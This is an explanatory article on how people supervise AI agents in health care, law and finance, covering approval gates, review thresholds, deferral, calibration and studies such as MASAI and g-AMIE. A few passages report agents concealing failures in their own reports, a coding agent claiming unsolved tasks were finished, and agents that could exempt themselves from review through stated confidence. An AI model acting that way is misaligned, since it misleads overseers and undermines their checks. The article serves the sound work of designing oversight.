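# Human supervision of AI agents in health care, legal work and financial technology

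## What it means to keep a person in the loop

Human supervision of AI agents means having people check, limit and correct the work of software in which an AI model carries out tasks on someone's behalf. It matters especially in medicine, law and finance, because one wrong output there can do more harm than many correct ones do good. It is usually called keeping a "human in the loop", a phrase with several meanings. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, note that it sometimes refers to people who supervise a model's training and sometimes to people who monitor a finished system while customers use it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the user must prevent harm that an automatic system might cause; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises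 the consequential act; and machine learning, where people's corrections are used to train the model further. A doctor who signs off an agent's prescription must both prevent harm and authorise the act, and any corrections the doctor makes may be used to train the next model.

### What makes a component agentic

A sepsis score or a chatbot's answer may be wrong, but it has no effect until a person or another program acts on it. An *agentic component*, by contrast, is a part of a larger system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps, such as querying records, drafting a document or starting a payment. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) made a similar distinction in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* when they recruited software developers for interviews. They counted a program as an agent if it planned and used tools to reach a goal, but not if it merely completed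 a line of code.

The larger system matters as much as the model. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe this system as a graph of agents, the tools they can call, the data they can read, and checkpoints where execution pauses to get human permission or missing information. An *approval gate* is a checkpoint where the agent must stop until a person approves, edits or rejects its proposal. Luo and Leon-Garcia stress that control must cover the tool calls, data accesses and hand-offs along the way, as well as the final product.

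Supervising an agent involves more than checking a risk score, where the supervisor judges one number. Mitchell and colleagues describe the supervisor of an agent as facing many intermediate actions and outputs, which arrive faster than anyone can properly review them, and an early mistake can spread into later steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it will complete a twenty-step task without error about 82% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because real mistakes are seldom independent and some steps hardly matter. Reading the agent's own summary may not reveal the mistakes, because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures.

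### Three cases

The first example is a clinic that receives a request to renew a patient's blood-pressure tablets. The agent reads the record, checks for recent test results and harmful drug interactions, and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or hands the request to a clinician. Handing a case to a person instead of completing it is called *escalation*. Utah has a pilot that works roughly this way.

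In a law firm, an agent searches for precedents, picks the ones that support the client's position and drafts a brief for the court. A lawyer signs it. False citations are the hazard that has drawn the most attention, and courts have already sanctioned lawyers for them.

The third case is a bank or payment company whose monitoring software raises an alert whenever a transaction looks like fraud or money laundering. An agent collects the customer's history, compares it with the transaction, and either closes the alert as harmless or passes it to an investigator, who already has many others waiting.

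### In the loop, on the loop, before and after

In the strict sense, *human in the loop* means that an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. *Human on the loop* means that outputs take effect by themselves while a person monitors and can intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a taxonomy from Baum and Laux, who call the person in the loop "constitutive" because the process yields no output without them. They call the person on the loop "corrective", meaning someone outside the normal chain of events who can change or stop what it produces.

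A simple test is to ask what happens when that person is off sick. If a clinician must approve every renewal, requests pile up and patients wait, but if the clinician only monitors, renewals keep going out with nobody watching. A shortage of reviewers therefore quickly causes a backlog when approval is required, unless people start approving without reading, but it may go unnoticed when clinicians only monitor.

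Baum and Laux conclude, contrary to ordinary usage, that proper oversight happens on the loop rather than in it. On their account, a person whose signature the process needs is part of that process. This view has some merit. A lawyer who signs a brief also wants it finished, and Mitchell and colleagues list this double role, pursuing a goal through the agent while supervising it, among the reasons that supervision fails. Still, a hospital that requires a signature usually wants the signer to catch errors, and it seems fair to judge the arrangement by whether the signer does.

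Whether review comes before or after the action is a separate matter. An approval gate always requires review before the action. A person on the loop may also be able to review a action in time, for example if a bank holds each suspicious payment for an hour so that an investigator can cancel it. Without a hold, the investigator may learn of the payment only from the next morning's log. For a transfer that nobody can recall, the hold is much more useful than the log, which comes too late to stop the payment. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), when an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible act, the exchange is notification rather than control.

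People can also do much of their supervising before an agent produces any output. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits before they gave the agent a task, planned jointly with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers, and developers can often test code and roll it back, while a pharmacist cannot take back a tablet that a patient has swallowed. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what kinds of supervision exist than of how well each would work in a clinic. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) emphasizes the earliest stage, where the person responsible writes down the rules, constraints and escalation conditions under which the agent will operate. It argues that the older in-the-loop and on-the-loop models assume identifiable points at which a person can step in, and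 that there may be no such points when an agent pursues a goal by acting.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the phrase "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. It describes approval of every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, which turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Reviewing aggregate performance can handle high volume but, according to the paper, reveals harm to individuals late. It recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which included people from energy and defence, nearly everyone described the human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a shift to the human on the loop. One interviewee spoke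 of releasing the human gradually as confidence in the system grows.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human supervision into monitoring, deciding and intervening. Its example is a radiologist who notices that a diagnostic system's outputs are inaccurate, overrides particular results, and reports the pattern to people who can fix the system. Without the authority to override results, the radiologist would be monitoring the system but not supervising it.

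### Why the errors weigh more than the successes

Suppose a correct output saves ten dollars' worth of a professional's time and a wrong one costs ten thousand dollars. (The sums are invented.) At 99 per cent accuracy, a hundred outputs save $990 and lose $10,000. More generally, if a correct output gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L*, and the probability of error is *p*, then letting outputs through unchecked pays only while

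(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, that is, while *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With these figures, the limit is about one error in a thousand. A level of accuracy that would be excellent for a music recommender can be disastrous in a pharmacy.

Vasant Dhar's Decision Automation Map, as the NYU Center for Data Science describes it, plots problems by how predictable they are and how much each error costs. This is a sensible start, but a single cost per error combines severity, reversibility and the delay before anyone discovers the mistake, which call for different kinds of supervision.

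*Severity* is the amount of harm a wrong output does, and it varies widely within one job. Renewing a skin cream that a patient no longer needs wastes a little money, but renewing a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys are failing may cause a fatal bleed. An error in a court filing can lead to anything from an embarrassing correction to a sanction and a damaged case.

*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the output, and for how long. The clinic can cancel a renewal until the patient takes the drug. A lawyer can withdraw a brief, but the judge may still impose a sanction. A bank can lift a mistaken hold on a customer's account in minutes, but it often can't recover money that a fraudster has moved through several other accounts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility first among its grounds for stopping an agent, ahead of scope, confidence, cost and novelty,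 and says that irreversible actions always warrant approval. This rule may be impractical, because its examples of irreversible actions include sending an e-mail, which an office agent might do hundreds of times a day.

*Delay before discovery* gets less attention than it deserves. Opposing lawyers have every reason to check citations, and a defrauded customer will usually complain. Nobody complains about a money-laundering alert that an agent wrongly closed, so the bank may learn of the mistake years later or never. Delay also increases harm, because an agent can repeat the same mistake until someone notices. If an agent handles 200 prescription renewals a day and makes a particular mistake in one of every hundred, a month's delay affects about 60 patients.

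Holding back an output can also cause harm. A patient whose prescription renewal is waiting for review may miss doses, and an honest customer whose account is frozen may miss a rent payment. Dinstein and Kim argue on similar grounds that some systems don't need a person in the loop. A customer-service chatbot that approves reimbursements may need one, they say, but periodic checks may be enough for a chatbot that helps people find a form. They add that when software enhances photographs by fixed, objective criteria, continuous human intervention is likely to introduce more errors than it removes.

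### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Engineers studied human supervision of partly autonomous machines long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, focusing particularly on *supervisory control*, in which a machine with its own sensors and computer acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person plans the work, gives the orders, monitors the machine and takes over when necessary.

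This work led people to describe automation by levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. Near the middle of the classic scale, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves; one level up, the person has a limited time to veto it; further up, the computer acts and informs the person afterwards. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A renewal agent could then read records without supervision but still need a signature to send anything. The paper also warns that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it.

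*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation affects the operators who remain. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft. She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave them an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be inexperienced when a problem calls for more skill than average. The operator also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.

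She also argued, citing experiments on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it. She concluded that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

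Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, revisited Bainbridge's argument with case studies from three fields that depend on technology, and Mitchell and colleagues now apply it to AI agents. The half-hour limit does not carry over directly, because a clinician working through a list of draft renewals is not watching a motionless dial. Her concern about loss of practice carries over better. A junior lawyer who only ever checks an agent's research may never learn to do the research, and an investigator who sees only the alerts that the agent could not settle misses the ordinary cases needed to learn what normal looks like. Mitchell and colleagues call the evidence for such effects in agents "emerging", and much of what they cite comes from programming and general use of chatbots. Bainbridge's worry is well founded for medicine, law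 and finance, but the size of these effects has to be measured in those fields.

Operators of an industrial plant monitor one plant of a fixed size, but people who review an AI agent's work may have to deal with growing output. A reviewer with eight hours can spend eight minutes on each of 60 outputs. If the agent produces 600, the reviewer can spend 48 seconds on each or check only one in ten properly. At 6,000, the choice is between less than five seconds each and one in a hundred. *Review capacity*, the number of outputs that the available reviewers can check properly in a given time, does not increase when the agent speeds up. An organisation can hire more reviewers, but hiring in proportion to the output would use up much of the saving it bought the agent to make. Clinics, law firms and banks therefore all have to decide where to direct a fixed amount of human attention as output grows.

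## Choosing which outputs a person must see

A clinic that cannot read every draft prescription renewal can choose which ones to read by comparing the expected cost of sending a draft out unread with the expected cost of having a pharmacist check it first. The comparison is a short formula, but some of its inputs are hard to obtain.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that a draft is wrong and *C* the cost of an error that nobody catches. Sending the draft out unread then costs *pC* on average. A review costs *r* in the pharmacist's time, whatever it turns up. The pharmacist catches a wrong draft with probability *d*, the *detection rate*, so an error still slips through with probability *p*(1 − *d*). If the draft is correct, the pharmacist rejects it anyway with probability *f*, and each such mistake costs *K*, for example because someone has to redo the work.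 With review, the expected cost is

*r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*C* + (1 − *p*)*fK*.

Review pays when this is less than *pC*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*r* + *fK*) / (*dC* + *fK*).

The right-hand side is the *review threshold*, the estimated probability of error above which an output goes to a person.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an uncaught error costs 20,000 dollars and a review costs 15. The pharmacist catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct drafts, and each wrong rejection costs 40 dollars. The threshold is then 17 / 14,002, or about 0.12 per cent, which is one error in roughly 820 drafts. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time has an error rate about eight times the threshold, so the pharmacist should read every draft unless the clinic can tell the risky ones from the safe ones. If an uncaught error cost only 200 dollars,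 the threshold would be about 12 per cent and all of the same agent's drafts could go out unread.

If the pharmacist catches only one error in five, the threshold rises to 17 / 4,002, or about 0.42 per cent. For a draft with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the average saving from review drops from about 123 dollars to about 23. Poor reviewers weaken the case for review because the clinic pays the same for less protection. Leaving more drafts unread is still not necessarily safe, since the errors cost as much as before. The formula only compares reviewing a draft with leaving it unread, and training the reviewers or taking the task away from the agent may be better than either. Because much depends on the detection rate, the clinic has to measure it rather than assume it.

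The formula also assumes the clinic can buy any amount of the pharmacist's time at 15 dollars a review. When more drafts exceed the threshold than the pharmacist can read, the clinic has to rank them by the likely savings per minute of review.

The formula needs a price for every harm, which is a harder problem. A clinic can estimate the cost of a hospital stay, but any figure for a death or a client's lost asylum claim is a moral judgement. A rule that minimises total cost may also leave one group of patients with most of the uncaught errors. A clinic can find errors in drafts below the threshold only if it reads some of them too.

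### From the reject option to learning to defer

With a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and never rejects a correct draft, the threshold falls to *r*/*C*, or 0.075 per cent in the example. This simpler rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerned pattern-recognition systems with a *reject option*, meaning they may decline to classify an input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates Chow's rule as saying that the system should abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds a fixed cost of rejecting.

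Rejecting more inputs lowers the number of errors, and Chow showed how to calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. In principle, a bank could use this result to estimate how many errors its agent makes without checking any alerts. However, the calculation assumes that the system's probabilities are correct, so the estimate can be wrong if they are not.

A fixed penalty for rejecting a case amounts to assuming that whoever takes over is equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves that the reject option is a special case of *learning to defer*, which trains the system to allow for the reviewer's errors. In the paper's example, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. With only a reject option, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, it may be better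 for the model to answer despite its uncertainty. For an illness that the doctor knows well, the model should hand over more cases than its own uncertainty would suggest.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, when all mistakes are equally bad, the system should defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the model's best answer. So a model that is 70 per cent sure of its answer should keep the case if the expert would get 60 per cent of such cases right. A model that is 95 per cent sure should hand the case over if the expert would get 99 per cent of such cases right. The framework can also include a penalty for asking the expert, which plays the same role as *r* above.

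Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. The training data contain the correct answer and the expert's decision for each past case. Training rewards the correct answer, and also rewards deferring when the expert was right.

Mozannar and Sontag show with a constructed example that it can fail to train the model by itself, estimate the expert's reliability separately, and compare the two afterwards. The data come from two groups, and the model can only separate the possible answers with a straight line. No single line suits both groups, but the expert is perfect on the larger one. Training the model alone produces a compromise that probably does badly on both groups. If the training takes the expert into account, the model can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

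The experiments in these papers did not closely resemble work in a clinic. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers on partly synthetic data, and Mozannar and Sontag used standard image and text collections, with artificial experts for the chest X-rays. Later work includes *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

Another difference is that the expert in these models decides the case afresh, while someone reviewing an agent's work usually starts from the agent's draft. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, may then make the reviewer worst at catching errors that look plausible. If so, records of how well the expert decides alone would overstate how many errors the reviewer catches. Many organisations also lack these records, which must include both the expert's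 decision and the correct answer for each past case. A radiology department can get correct answers from biopsies, but it is less clear where a law firm would get them.

### Estimating the probability of error

The threshold calculation takes *p* as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it for each brief or prescription. The threshold is useful only if those estimates are *calibrated*. For example, about 1 per cent of the outputs with an estimated error probability of 1 per cent should turn out to be wrong. A score can rank drafts correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. If it understates the risk of every draft by a factor of ten, a fixed threshold will let far too many through without review.

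The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is, but language models are not reliable at this. In a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list frequent misstatement of confidence as one of language models' failings, along with fabricated answers and sensitivity to small changes in wording. They add that these failings remain hard to characterise scientifically. This makes them difficult to correct with a simple adjustment, such as doubling every error probability the model states.

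In software development, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted its work as finished in every run, but an external test showed that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent of them. Submitting work is not the same as stating a probability, but a firm that treated submission as a sign that nobody needed to check the work would have accepted more failures than successes from this model. Jarmak recommends checking the work itself instead of relying on the agent's confidence. That is easier for code, which can often be tested, than for a legal argument.

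Another method is to run the agent several times on the same case and see whether the results agree. If eight of ten runs give one dose and two give another, a pharmacist should probably review the case. However, agreement measures only consistency, and an agent that reads an outdated allergy list may make the same mistake in all ten runs. Ten matching runs are also too few to distinguish an error probability of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. With free text, a person or a program also has to judge whether two differently worded briefs agree.

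*Conformal methods* use past cases to set the cut-off. The organisation takes *n* cases with known answers and gives each a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, where α is the error rate it will tolerate. For a new case, the system keeps every possible answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. It goes ahead if only one answer remains and sends the case to a person if several do.

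The set of remaining answers will contain the right one with probability at least 1 − α, if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. This guarantee does not require the model's own probabilities to be correct, but it is an average over all cases. When only one answer remains, nobody reviews the case, and that answer may be wrong more often than α. The method also works most naturally with a fixed list of answers, such as the codes for closing an alert, and a legal brief has no such list.

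Thresholds as low as 0.12 per cent require a lot of data, whatever the method. To be 95 per cent confident that drafts with a certain score have an error rate below that threshold, a clinic would need to check nearly 2,500 of them and find no errors. At 200 renewals a day, it could do this in a couple of weeks if they all had that score. A law firm that files 200 briefs a year would need more than twelve years, and the agent would have changed many times by then.

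### Confident errors and changed case mix

A review threshold can only help with errors that score above it. If 80 per cent of an agent's errors do, and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors they see, they catch 56 per cent of all errors. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 80 per cent. The rest are confident errors that never reach a reviewer, and they are a particular worry with language models, whose wrong answers can be as fluent and detailed as their right ones.

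*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, showed that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of data and reported better results on remote-sensing images. A clinic could similarly set separate thresholds if it found that its agent was overconfident about insulin but not about blood-pressure tablets. This can correct for overconfidence the clinic knows about, but it doesn't help when a wrong draft gets the same score as correct drafts of its kind.

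Calibration can also worsen over time because the cases change. If a clinic takes over a practice with many kidney patients, error probabilities that were right for its old patients may be much too low for the new ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a sepsis model already in use that performed poorly when independent researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Nobody had noticed in routine use that its calibration had decayed. Sánchez observes that clinicians can recognise an output that plainly contradicts the patient in front of them, but decay across a whole group of patients is much harder to see when treating them individually. In finance, fraudsters also adapt, and may imitate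 transactions that previously looked safe.

### Fixed rules

An organisation can avoid estimating probabilities by deciding in advance that a person must see certain outputs, such as any payment over a set amount or any prescription renewal for a pregnant patient.

Such rules are closer to the formula than they look. An amount limit is the review threshold with *p* held constant. For example, if every payment has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a wrong payment costs the bank its full amount, and the other figures are as before, review is worth its cost for payments above about 2,400 dollars. A cut-off on a risk score is the same threshold with *C* held constant. A rule about irreversible actions selects cases where *C* is high because nobody can repair the damage. A rule about a patient group often reflects both a high *C* and doubt about *p*, since the group may be rare in the data behind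 the score.

Rules are safer than scores when the organisation cannot verify the score's accuracy near the review threshold. This applies to the law firm with 200 briefs a year and to any organisation that has just installed a new model or taken on a new kind of case. Rules are also safer when an error would be catastrophic. If an uncaught error costs a million dollars and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is about one in 41,000, and few scores are accurate enough to distinguish such a small probability from zero. Finally, rules are safer when somebody may gain from a low score. A fraudster will try to look ordinary, and an agent whose stated confidence decides whether anyone checks its work can in effect exempt itself from review.

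The rule must also bind the agent. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing the permitted behaviour into a specification that separate software enforces, so that the limits do not depend on the agent's compliance. Their prototype, which has some of these mechanisms, is evidence that the design can run, but not of how many errors it would prevent in a hospital or bank. For coding agents, Jarmak recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, while always requiring approval for certain actions. Evidence from one class does not count towards another. By the same reasoning, a thousand correct renewals of cholesterol tablets would not justify letting an agent renew insulin unsupervised.

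However, a fixed rule such as an amount limit sends every large but routine payment to an investigator and lets a small fraudulent one pass, and anyone who knows the limit can split a payment to stay under it. A rule also covers only the dangers its writer thought of. It therefore seems best to apply the rules first and use the score for the remaining cases, so that the score can add cases to the review queue but never remove one that a rule put there.

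### Risk scores in Swedish breast screening

Some of the best evidence for using risk scores to direct human attention comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although radiologists are scarce and very few of the women screened have cancer. MASAI tested whether software could identify the examinations that need only one reader.

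Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites either to standard double reading or to reading with a program called Transpara. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were to read the images without the marks before switching them on.

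*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44.2 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Screening nevertheless detected more cancers in the AI group (338, or 6.4 per thousand women) than in the control group (262, or 5.0 per thousand). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

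An earlier safety analysis of about 80,000 women shows how the reduction was possible. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, broke down the 244 cancers that radiologists had found in the AI group by that point:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
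| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | about 210 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | about 14 |

About 7 per cent of the examinations contained 85 per cent of the detected cancers, so a second reading of those examinations was far more likely to be useful. The table includes only the cancers that radiologists found, so if the single reader of a low-scoring examination overlooked a tumour, it would be missing from the first row.

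For that reason the trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are found after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval is an 18 per cent increase, below the 20 per cent that the researchers had decided beforehand was the most they would accept.

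The counts do not establish that AI reduced missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly announced "fewer missed cancer cases" with AI, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, which was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

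Choosing which examinations get a second reader probably does not explain the additional cancers, because removing a reader does not by itself reveal more tumours. The marks on the images may have helped, as may knowing the score. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting this to reduce false alarms on low-risk images and missed cancers on high-risk ones. In such an arrangement, the reviewer's detection rate may well depend on the score they see, rather than being fixed as the formula assumes. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the program.

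The trial used fixed rules as well as scores. Examinations that the program failed to process went to standard double reading, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Radiologists kept the final decision. The researchers told them to recall women in the highest-risk 1 per cent unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women the program put in that category.

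The results may not fully apply to other screening programmes, because all the radiologists worked at one Swedish centre, most were experienced, and the trial used one make of mammography machine. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

The meaning of a score can also change when the software is updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1 per cent for the older one. Both gave it to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers. A programme that relied on the top score alone would therefore have failed to flag more than half of the interval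 cancers, although some of them may not have been visible at screening.

MASAI tested a prediction tool, so it did not address some of the problems that agents raise. The program rated images but did not write anything or take any action. Its score estimated the risk of cancer, whereas a clinic supervising an agent needs to know the probability that the agent has made a mistake. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial supports using scores to decide which examinations get a second human reader. That is a much smaller step than letting low-risk outputs through without any human review. The researchers could also find missed cancers, because Sweden registers cancer cases and the women returned to the health system when they fell ill. A bank has no comparable register of the money laundering that its agent failed to report.

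## The approval step before an output takes effect

When a rule or risk score routes a draft prescription renewal to a clinician, the agent pauses for the clinician's approval. How much protection this gives depends partly on whether the clinician sees the patient's record or only the agent's summary, and on whether the software holds the draft or sends it anyway if the clinician never answers.

### From proposal to decision

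The agent first submits a proposal. For a prescription renewal, this should include the exact prescription that the pharmacy will receive, the agent's reasons, and the record entries it relied on. If the agent submits only a description, such as "renew the usual tablets", and the clinician approves it, the pharmacy receives a dose that nobody has checked. An approval should cover only one version of the draft, and lapse if the agent changes the draft or a new test result arrives.

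The clinician may see less than the agent provided. An interface can show a two-line summary on the screen and put the test results behind a link, and a clinician with forty drafts to review may never open the link.

The clinician can then approve the draft, which sends it unchanged, or edit it and send the corrected version. The clinician can also reject the draft, after which the agent may try again, or take over the case from the agent and telephone the patient. A gate that offers only approval and rejection is awkward for someone who thinks the draft is nearly right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web-browsing agent that paused for permission, and four of them wanted to suggest an alternative.

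The software should log the draft, the evidence shown to the reviewer, the model version, the reviewer's name, the decision and the final text. With both the draft and the final text, the clinic can later check whether the reviewer's changes helped. The log should also record when the reviewer opened the draft and when they decided, because an approval two seconds after opening a ten-page draft suggests that the reviewer didn't read it.

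Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if no reviewer answers. Holding the draft is the obvious default for a bank transfer, but a clinic would do better to pass an unanswered prescription renewal to a second clinician after a few hours. If the system instead sends the draft when the time expires, approval is no longer required, and the reviewer becomes a human on the loop with a limited time to object.

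### Google's g-AMIE study

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of approval step in simulated medical consultations. AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's research system for interviewing patients and suggesting diagnoses. The study used a version called g-AMIE (AMIE with guardrails), which interviewed patients by text but left all individual advice to a doctor, who reviewed the case afterwards. The researchers call this *asynchronous oversight* because the doctor need not be present during the interview.

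One agent interviewed the patient. It took a general history, listed possible diagnoses, asked further questions to narrow the list, and then gave the patient a summary to correct. A second agent checked each reply for individual advice (a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient) before the patient saw it, and could rewrite the reply up to three times. The researchers added this check because an anxious patient is likely to ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. After the interview, a third agent drafted a message to the patient and a SOAP note, a standard medical format that covers what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment), and the next steps (plan).

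Ten doctors helped design the review screen, called the clinician cockpit. It showed the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The reviewing doctor could edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

In the trial, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced doctors then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate panel of doctors judged the results.

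| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Doctors spent about 40 per cent less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different doctors. If it holds, a doctor could review about 17 cases in the time ten consultations take. This gain is worthwhile but small compared with the number of interviews that software can conduct at once. g-AMIE's notes were longer than the human clinicians' notes and took slightly more time to review.

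### What the doctors' edits achieved

The last row of the table shows that the reviewing doctor's edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases, worsened it in 13 (21.7 per cent) and made no difference in 43. Yet across the three groups, reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 per cent of the sections they reviewed.

One explanation is that g-AMIE's diagnoses left little room for improvement. A change is more likely to harm a good draft than a poor one, and edits improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often than g-AMIE's (in 10 and 12 cases out of 60). Vedadi and colleagues add that this could be regression to the mean, because diagnoses that scored unusually well partly by luck would tend to score lower on a second rating whatever the reviewer did.

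Besides trying to improve the diagnosis, the reviewers shortened g-AMIE's long notes, removed invented details and added advice to seek more urgent care. Their edits tended to improve the follow-up recommendations but worsen the choice of tests. In interviews, several reviewers described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time.

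The panel thought the reviewer had made the right decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3 per cent, it judged that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7 per cent, that there was too little information to send any message. Either the reviewers made many poor edits or experienced doctors disagree about what makes a good message. A hospital that wants to grade its reviewers would first have to agree on a standard for messages.

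The approval step may still have been worthwhile. Rewording a sound draft takes time and may do harm, but stopping one dangerous message could justify many uneventful reviews. The trial was too small to measure that benefit. If an agent makes a dangerous error once in every hundred consultations, a sample of 60 will more likely than not contain none. The researchers also did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial does not show what share of errors reviewers catch. It does suggest that clinics should ask reviewers to correct mistakes and leave adequate wording alone.

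Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. Actors played the patients, the consultations were by text only, and nobody had trained the reviewers for the task. The interviewing clinicians were not used to withholding advice, so their scores are a poor guide to how well they normally work. A single rater judged whether each interview contained advice. When three raters had labelled earlier conversations, they agreed only 80 per cent of the time. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

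### Watching the conversation live

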